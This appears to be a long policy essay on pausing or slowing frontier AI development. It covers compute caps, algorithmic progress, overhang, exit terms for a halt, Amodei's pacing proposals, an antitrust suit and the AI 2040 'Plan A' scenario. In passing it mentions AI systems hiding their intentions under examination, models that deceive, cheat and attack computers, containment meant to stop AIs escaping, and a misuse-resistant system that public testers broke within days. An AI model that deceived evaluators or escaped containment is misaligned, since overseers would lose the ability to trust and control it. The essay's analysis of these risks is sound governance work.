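A cap would last longer if better methods depended on large training runs, because it would then also slow the search for those methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with old and new methods. An earlier study had estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scales, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100 times, or at most about 1.5 times a year. Most of the rest came from changes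 that help more as training runs get larger, above all the switch to the transformer.

This makes a cap more promising, but less so at the size MIRI proposes. Ho calculates that the same results imply a gain of about 2.2-fold a year for runs of 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of MIRI's cap. After five years at that rate, a training run at the cap would match one that used 55 times as much compute at the start, rather than 243 times. Ho also warns that the experiments were tiny, so the figure relies on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, and that they didn't test the effect of better data.

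Discovering a method can take much less computing than using it. In Barnett's catalogue of 36 recent innovations, a handful of chips was enough for about half. Nine needed almost no training, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. However, the computing used for the others grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median one would take about 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap would start to hinder researchers. The catalogue also leaves out the computing used for failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. But researchers who were short of chips would look harder for ideas that need little computing.

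Nobody knows how well automated researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gets opposite answers from two models. In one, research labour substitutes easily for computing, so automated researchers could keep improving methods with the chips they had. In the other, experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, so extra researchers achieve little without extra chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) still called the evidence mixed.

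Barnett thinks governments would need to restrict research as well if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that even the strictest hardware controls wouldn't stop language models from improving. It cites DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the frontier although its Chinese developer was short of the best chips.

### What builds up while developers wait

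Overhang is capacity that builds up unused during a halt. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists it among the ways a pause could backfire. If chips and algorithms kept improving, AI might advance explosively once governments lifted the halt. That could be riskier than steady progress, and people would have had no chance to adapt to the systems in between.

The size of the overhang depends on what the halt restrains. Suppose the total computing power of all chips doubles every six months, methods improve threefold a year, and a research ban cuts that pace to a tenth. After two years, developers could use the following multiples of what they had at the start.

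| What the halt restrains | More computing | Better methods | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Training and research | 16 | 1.2 | 20 |
| Training and chip growth | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| All three | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A 144-fold increase would speed up development by much less than 144 times. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), quadrupling the computing used for research only doubles its speed. Even so, Gan's equations imply that a stretch of development that takes 18 months at full speed would take only about six and a half months after a two-year pause in which chips kept accumulating, and less if methods also improved. The pause would give people time to prepare, but the most dangerous stage would then pass in about a third of the time.

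The jump could be smaller if people and AI systems can't use so much capacity well at once. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, who argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and recombining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers.

Advocates of a halt have two better replies. One is to limit chip production as well as training, which would also keep the time available to respond to a breakout from shrinking. The other is to lift the halt gradually. If governments tripled the cap on training compute every six months, it would rise from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP in about two years, and they could stop raising it if a new model proved dangerous. But as training methods improved, each step would increase capabilities by more than the added compute alone would.

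The extra chips could even make the restart safer. Gan points out that if a laboratory starts a year late, with four times the computing power, it can follow its original path with an eighth of its chips instead of half and use the rest for safety research. In one version of Gan's plan, the laboratory first puts all its chips into safety research and then develops at the original pace. This cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. But customers would get no service for the first two years and 13 per cent less value over five.

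Gan's laboratory has no rival, so gradual release looks easier there than it would be in practice. When a halt ended, companies would have to hold back just as they had the most unused chips and the fewest legal limits on using them. A halt would therefore need rules that stayed in force after it ended, with inspectors still in place.

### Pressure from inside

A halt that worked would also prevent the catastrophe that would have shown it was needed, so many people would conclude that there had never been any danger. Bostrom adds that pausing too early could make governments less willing to pause later, when a pause would help more.

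The companies would encourage such doubts. Barnett notes that their leaders rose partly because they believed in the benefits of advanced AI, and expects them to lobby against restraint much as they now lobby against regulation. They could also use their own models to persuade the public. An AI company has apparently already funded an AI-generated news site set up to discredit critics of the industry.

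Companies have invested in data centres expecting models to keep improving, so a halt could cause heavy losses and perhaps a recession. Letting people keep using existing AI would reduce the damage and preserve many of the benefits. But the more an economy depended on AI, the more its businesses would want the next version.

Elections could also lead a country to abandon a halt. The United States has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice as presidents changed. A country that rejoins a climate agreement can resume cutting emissions. But a country that left an AI halt for four years might train a dangerous model in that time, and rejoining wouldn't undo this, because nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted.

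### The cost of waiting

The most serious argument against a long halt is that people would die waiting for medical advances that superintelligence might bring. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom assumes that the average person now has 40 years left, and that a safe superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of everyone dying was below 97 per cent.

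This is only a starting point, since governments could also wait while safety improved. Let p be the risk of catastrophe today, r the rate at which it falls, m₀ the present death rate (1/40 a year) and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The wait that maximises average life expectancy is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or no wait at all if the formula gives a negative number. It produces these delays, in years:

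| Risk of catastrophe today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14 | 14 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

In this model, a long wait makes sense only if the danger is great and safety research is slow. If the research is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it achieves almost nothing, waiting usually isn't worth the deaths that occur in the meantime. Only a very pessimistic view of the danger would justify a halt of several decades, although the model gives longer delays if people value the distant future less or are averse to gambling with their lives.

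The model counts only people already alive. If future generations count too, extinction is a far greater loss, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that this could justify even very long delays. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the newer paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. But Bostrom says the analysis leaves out too much to support any particular policy. Still, the argument would be politically powerful during a halt, since the old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch.

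Bostrom tentatively advises moving quickly to artificial general intelligence, then pausing for some months or a few years before fully deploying it. Safety researchers might learn most during that pause, because they could study the actual system. But a halt would be much harder to enforce then than before the system was built. Barnett points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to watch very small groups of chips, and a thief could copy the model.

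### Deciding when a halt has done its job

Finke surveyed earlier international agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found none that specified when its purpose would be fulfilled. They mostly set out how an unhappy member could leave. This would be a serious gap for an AI halt, because most of its supporters want it to end some day. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes lifting a halt once people have "justified confidence" that advanced AI wouldn't cause a catastrophe, but leaves most of the planning for that period for later.

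Finke compares several conditions for relaxing a training cap.

| Condition | Tracks the real danger | Easy to verify | Respects sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
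| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The last condition fits the purpose of a halt best, but someone has to decide what counts as enough. A council of experts could decide, though governments might reject its judgement or worry about different dangers. A fixed test would leave less to argue about but might be wrong. Finke describes an AI system built to resist misuse. Paid testers spent 3,000 hours on it, and none of them got harmful output in every one of the ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Companies with billions of dollars at stake would try at least as hard to pass a test without making their systems safe.

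Finke therefore recommends a fixed term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. In extraordinary circumstances a member could leave with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members would have time to react if an outsider suddenly began to catch up.

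Four months is a short time if the departing member is the threat. The MIRI draft's stricter exit terms would be safer, but great powers might refuse to sign them. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI.

A known end date would give companies a reason to prepare before the halt ends. A gigawatt data centre takes about a year to build even on the fastest current plans, so a company that expected the cap to lift in January would want to start building the previous January. It could also hire researchers and prepare training data without breaking the cap. Its rivals would see this and do the same, and a government that had meant to renew the halt might decide doing so had become too risky. The agreement would have to restrict these preparations too, which would make it harder to enforce.

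### A halt that never ends

Some opponents of a pause fear instead that it would be too hard to end. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors for what was meant to be three months. That summer the government decided to abandon nuclear power, and the last reactor closed in 2023. An AI pause could similarly become permanent, especially if governments insisted on the kind of formal proof that Carlsmith warns against. An AI system might hide its intentions even under close examination, so such a proof could be decades away.

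Overhang could make this worse, because the longer a halt lasted, the larger the jump people would expect when it ended, and the more reason each government would have to put off ending it. Bostrom describes another trap, in which the people in charge always prefer to wait a little longer, and their successors feel the same when the new date arrives. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but is less sure that it would if a single international body controlled the timing.

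Biologists who paused some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 resumed them within about two years because they had agreed on laboratory precautions. German opponents of nuclear power, by contrast, didn't want a safer way to restart it. An AI halt would be more likely to end as planned if its supporters mainly wanted better safety methods, and more likely to become permanent if the public came to see superintelligence itself as unacceptable.

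A permanent halt would also need much stronger enforcement than a short one. If research normally makes computing power three times as useful each year, then even at a tenth of that speed, the computing power allowed under a fixed cap would be 243 times as useful after 50 years. Governments might have to monitor ordinary computers and ordinary researchers, and some critics expect a worldwide police state. If governments weren't willing to go that far, the halt would probably fail. In the first decade, collapse seems a greater danger than permanence, because rival governments would have to keep renewing an agreement that costs their companies a fortune. If the halt survived that long, the companies that wanted to end it might have shrunk or turned to other work, and it would be more likely to become permanent.

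The default rule matters for both dangers. Under Finke's plan, the halt lapses unless every member renews it, so one impatient government can end it. Requiring every member's agreement to lift the halt would instead let one cautious government prolong it indefinitely. As a compromise, the cap could rise slowly whenever members failed to agree, so that neither government would gain much by blocking a decision.

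## Slowing down instead of stopping

A speed limit on AI development would require less sacrifice from everyone than a halt. Companies could keep selling better models, patients would not have to wait decades for medical advances that AI might bring, and governments would not have to negotiate a restart. If countries abandon agreements mainly because the sacrifice grows too large, a speed limit should last longer than a halt.

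A country would also gain less by cheating on a slowdown than on a halt. Suppose a six-month lead is enough to win. During a halt, a country that secretly develops AI at full speed gains a month of lead every month, so it wins in six months. If the agreement lets both countries advance at half speed, the cheating country gains only half a month every month and needs a year. With the five weak detection methods in the earlier example, the chance of exposing a secret data centre is 39 per cent in six months and 63 per cent in a year.

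Cheating is harder for inspectors to recognise under a speed limit on AI development than under a halt. Any large training run at the frontier violates a halt, but a speed limit allows such runs, so inspectors have to show that a particular run exceeded the limit.

### Why a line is easier to hold than a rate

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, which people settle on because each expects the other to think of it.

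He argued that enemies find limits in the same way, and gave the example of poison gas in the Second World War. The rule "no gas" needed no explanation, while "some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom. A country that used a little could not have expected its enemy to stop at the same amount.

A speed limit lacks an advantage of "no training", which is an obvious place to set the limit. Amodei has suggested that a new model should wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successor, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days. None of these numbers stands out, so a rival could always ask for a few days less.

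The nuclear test talks stalled over how many inspections to allow each year, and succeeded once the negotiators agreed to ban tests in the air but allow them underground. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union tried another number, limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons. Seismologists could misjudge the size of an explosion by a factor of about two. American officials later accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, and the treaty did not take effect until 1990.

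AI capabilities are harder to measure than explosions. Suppose an agreement allowed the length of tasks AI can complete to double once a year, and one country let it double every 3.6 months. After six months, that country's models would be at only about 2.2 times the limit. METR's upper estimate of the task length Claude Opus 4.6 could handle was 5.5 times its central estimate. With uncertainty that large, the country could cheat for about a year before anyone could be confident it was doing so.

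Negotiators could get around this by replacing the rate with a series of fixed limits. A training cap could rise on set dates, for example, so that inspectors always had a definite number to check. Negotiators could also limit the share of computing power that companies use for research. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, suggests 20 per cent, with the rest going to customers. A halt needs numbers too. The MIRI draft, for instance, contains three thresholds for training and another for chips. The only really simple rule is a ban on all training, which would also stop much harmless work.

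Pacing also requires somebody to approve each step, a difficulty that a halt avoids. Carlsmith thinks this is manageable within one country, where a regulator can read a company's secret methods, judge whether the next model is safe enough and keep the secrets from competitors. Rival countries have no neutral regulator to do this for them. If an American company explained its methods to an international body with Chinese staff, the US government would assume that the Chinese government had learned them and could use them in a secret project.

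Inspectors enforcing a complete stop need to learn much less than those enforcing a slowdown. Carlsmith still wants a system that can approve progress, partly because he thinks governments are less likely to adopt a stop with no way forward. He also thinks a large coalition controlling compute could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, and that those years would be the most valuable for safety research.

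### Amodei's plan

Amodei's September 2026 essay proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks, so they could check its safety promises and examine how it trains its models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allowed.

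In 2023, Amodei saw little sense in a slowdown because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying those models to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models deceive, cheat and attack computers well enough to be worth studying, so extra time would be useful.

Anthropic took the first step alone, and in October it agreed to let METR assess it. In November Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. According to Parekh, it would require risk assessments whenever training or internal use of a frontier model begins, testing by the government or licensed auditors, and embedded evaluators. The other two principles would directly limit speed: the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen, and capability thresholds that would block training or deployment until safety and security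 caught up.

Anthropic's voluntary version is much weaker. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to the pressure on AI companies to keep pace and satisfy investors. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems. Parekh adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

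Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, less than three months. Over the same six generations, the waits Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months, about the extra year or two he says could greatly reduce the risk.

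Even this estimate is too high, because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. If the new model would make research 25 per cent faster than the old one, a 14-day wait would delay progress by less than three days, and a 90-day wait by 18. Six 90-day waits would then add up to a delay of about three and a half months. The wait slows progress more as AI does more of the research, because each new model then makes a larger difference. For now, its main value is that evaluators can examine a model before researchers use it to develop the next one. To delay progress by a year or more, governments would probably need the capability thresholds.

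### How much lead there is to spend

Anyone who slows down alone loses some or all of their lead. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. The table uses Häggström's six generations to show how long each wait could be before the lead was gone. It counts each day of waiting as a day of lead lost, which overstates both the loss and the time gained.

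| Who slows down | Lead available | Wait per generation that uses it up |
|---|---|---|
| One company | 3 months over the next company | 15 days |
| The United States | 7 months over China | 35 days |
| The United States, if China has less to copy | 12 months | 60 days |
| The United States and China equally | No lead lost | No limit set by the race |

The three months in the first row are a guess at what "a few months" means. Anthropic's 14 days are close to the longest that a company with such a lead could wait. A 90-day wait would use up the American lead on any of these estimates. A law that strict would therefore work only if China slowed down too, unless each day of waiting actually shortens the lead by much less than a day.

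Häggström rejects this kind of calculation. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its competitors do. He sides with those in a recent debate who want companies to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Carlsmith considers dropping out of the race a legitimate form of restraint and notes that a company could keep publishing safety research afterward. But stopping would be worthwhile only if the company gained more through its example than it lost in influence.

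Amodei also believes in setting an example, but he wants to do it from a leading position in the field. Anthropic tells recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of its safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take an interest in the practice. This may work for practices that are easy to adopt. It is less clear that competitors would copy one that delays them by weeks, and Anthropic itself chose the short wait while recommending the long one.

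### Companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Senior employees of several leading AI developers acknowledged this problem before Amodei's essay. In July 2026, they signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research.

An agreement among the companies would remove some of that pressure, but it may be illegal. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers across the United States. The complaint relies largely on the events of 12 September, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Amodei published his essay that day, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis each publicly agreed with his proposals. The plaintiffs say this amounted to an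 agreement among rivals to improve their products more slowly, which would give subscribers less for their money. They also cite the July statement as a sign that the coordination began earlier.

The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation either. If the courts agreed, the law would allow the weakest form of pacing, a slowdown by one company, and the strongest, a slowdown ordered by the government, but not a private agreement between companies. Amodei had foreseen this problem and written that the government should mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them. A compulsory waiting period would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to agree on anything.

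The plaintiffs' lead lawyer argues that private deals between powerful companies would also be a dangerous way to manage AI safety. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire, written before the pacing plan, accused Anthropic of using the Chinese threat to justify rules that would entrench its position. Amodei's draft answers part of this charge by exempting companies well behind the frontier. They would be free to catch up, and a threshold would stop the leader first.

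Still, leading companies can most easily afford evaluators and safety staff, so pacing favours them much as a halt would. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent on the morning it announced its delays. This is weak evidence, but it suggests investors didn't expect caution to cost the company much. The advantage to leading companies is a good reason to have somebody else write the thresholds, but it doesn't show that thresholds are unnecessary.

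### A gift to China

The most influential objection in Washington is that America would hand its lead to China if it slowed down. Anthropic made a similar argument in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, writing that America's task was largely "to avoid squandering our advantage" in compute. Amodei's plan tries to address this concern by slowing the companies while tightening export controls on chips.

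Kokotajlo, by contrast, thinks Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that slowing the United States would slow China too. He therefore recommends that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. If he is right, the third row of the table is more realistic than the second. But nobody has measured how much Chinese companies copy American ones, and in Gan's model a leader that slows down alone can raise the risk for everyone.

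Both answers justify giving up some of the lead, but not all of it. Carlsmith, who wants governments to be able to restrain AI, thinks people worried about safety have been too reluctant to admit the trade-off. A democracy that slows down could leave an authoritarian government in permanent control, and he doesn't think anyone can ignore that possibility just because extinction would be worse. The trade-off matters less to people who expect any developer to lose control of superintelligence.

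If democracies coordinated, their companies could slow down without losing ground to one another, but they would all lose ground to China. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that risks on the scale Amodei describes need a wider system, with the United Nations involved in verification.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for two rivals to slow down together is *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It describes what the group thinks should happen, which it calls Plan A. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments intervene.

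Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains the steps. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. They move nearly all the chips to licensed data centres, where each side can send auditors and install monitoring equipment. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. Development pauses in the mid-2030s, when AIs are at about the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment in data centres designed so that the AIs could not escape even if they tried. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue.

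Plan A proposes slowing AI development and then halting it. It predicts that any agreement will eventually collapse, so it would delay the halt until AI models are working as capable researchers. The halt would then begin at a more dangerous time than today, because anyone who stole a copy of one of those models would have an expert researcher.

A slowdown would still have enormous benefits if the scenario is right about the economy. In the scenario, output grows by about 85 per cent in one year in the early 2030s, and by 2036 only 8 per cent of Americans have paid jobs, while a public dividend supports everyone. A government might find a slowdown easier to defend than a halt, though voters who had lost their jobs might not feel any slowdown.

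The authors estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips and that a project using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to become decisive. Koopmanschap and Barten thought that about 5 per cent might stay unaccounted for, more than three times as much. Carlsmith calculates that, at the recent pace of algorithmic progress, a developer with only 1 per cent of a paused leader's compute would catch up in about four and a half years. He expects progress to slow during a pause, and Plan A would deliberately suppress it.

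The authors put a secret project's chance of victory below 10 per cent and conclude that cheating would not be worthwhile. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog replied that China could gain from the deal anyway, because it slows America whether or not the secret project succeeds. That is true, and the authors expect China to sign partly because it is behind and an enforced tie would suit it.

The United States would have to want the tie as well. Under Plan A, companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models, and others catch up. A METR staff member, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, welcomes this because outsiders could spot dangers that nobody had thought to ask about. In its own assessments, METR had to justify its questions in advance, and companies could redact what they had told it. But the staff member accepts that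 full openness would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead, and expects that governments will probably have to settle for auditing. In terms of the table, the leader loses none of its lead if everyone waits equally, but gives up all of it under Plan A in return for transparency.

The greatest danger is that the deal collapses. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that computing power in the scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then broke down, a race would begin with some 10,000 times as much computing power as before. Kokotajlo's remedy is to make the build-up reversible. Each country would keep the means to destroy the other's chips, so that a breakdown would lead to the destruction of the data centres built since the deal.

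Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that this would be stable. Some Chinese data centres would be in Canada and some American ones in Mongolia, and he objects that the host countries have their own interests and would bargain over the data centres. He also argues that vulnerable data centres wouldn't necessarily make anyone safer. By 2040 the economy would depend on them, so a government might hesitate to destroy them, or might strike first for fear of losing its own. Building fewer chips looks safer. One of the scenario's authors, replying to readers in an AI Futures Project discussion, counted a version with tight compute limits among about five plans that can compete with Plan A.

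*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds the criticism that Plan A has no real procedures for making decisions. The two governments can see each other's research and talk about what to forbid, but the plan gives them no way to resolve a disagreement about raising the ceiling. Schelling's problem would therefore return every time the ceiling was due to rise.

The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent.

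### The case for a ban

Some people think slowing down isn't enough. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He first read Amodei as offering to slow down to 50, but revised that to 85 after the November essay. He argues that the driver has to stop if nobody knows where the edge is.

The nonprofit ControlAI campaigns for governments to prohibit superintelligence. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, would forbid superintelligence for 20 years and also outlaw AI systems that improve other AI systems. US Senator Bernie Sanders proposed an outright ban in a September 2026 bill. His bill would need the same majorities as Senator Warner's much milder safety bill, which a single objection blocked that month.

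Like Schelling's "no gas", a ban is a rule that voters can understand and that a government can't break just a little. But people who agree on the wording may disagree about what it prohibits. Nobody can measure in advance whether a training run will produce superintelligence, so a working ban needs thresholds well below it, and those are as arbitrary as a waiting period. By the end of 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's campaign. The statement they signed warned against superintelligence but asked for binding regulation of the most powerful systems rather than a ban.

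A slowdown could also become a halt. Amodei's fifth principle would block training whenever safety had fallen behind, so if it were strictly enforced and safety research stalled, training would stop. The chip registers and inspectors needed for pacing would already be in place.

Advocates of a ban on AI development have reason to fear that a slowdown would make a ban less likely. After the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced nuclear fallout, much of the public pressure for disarmament went away.
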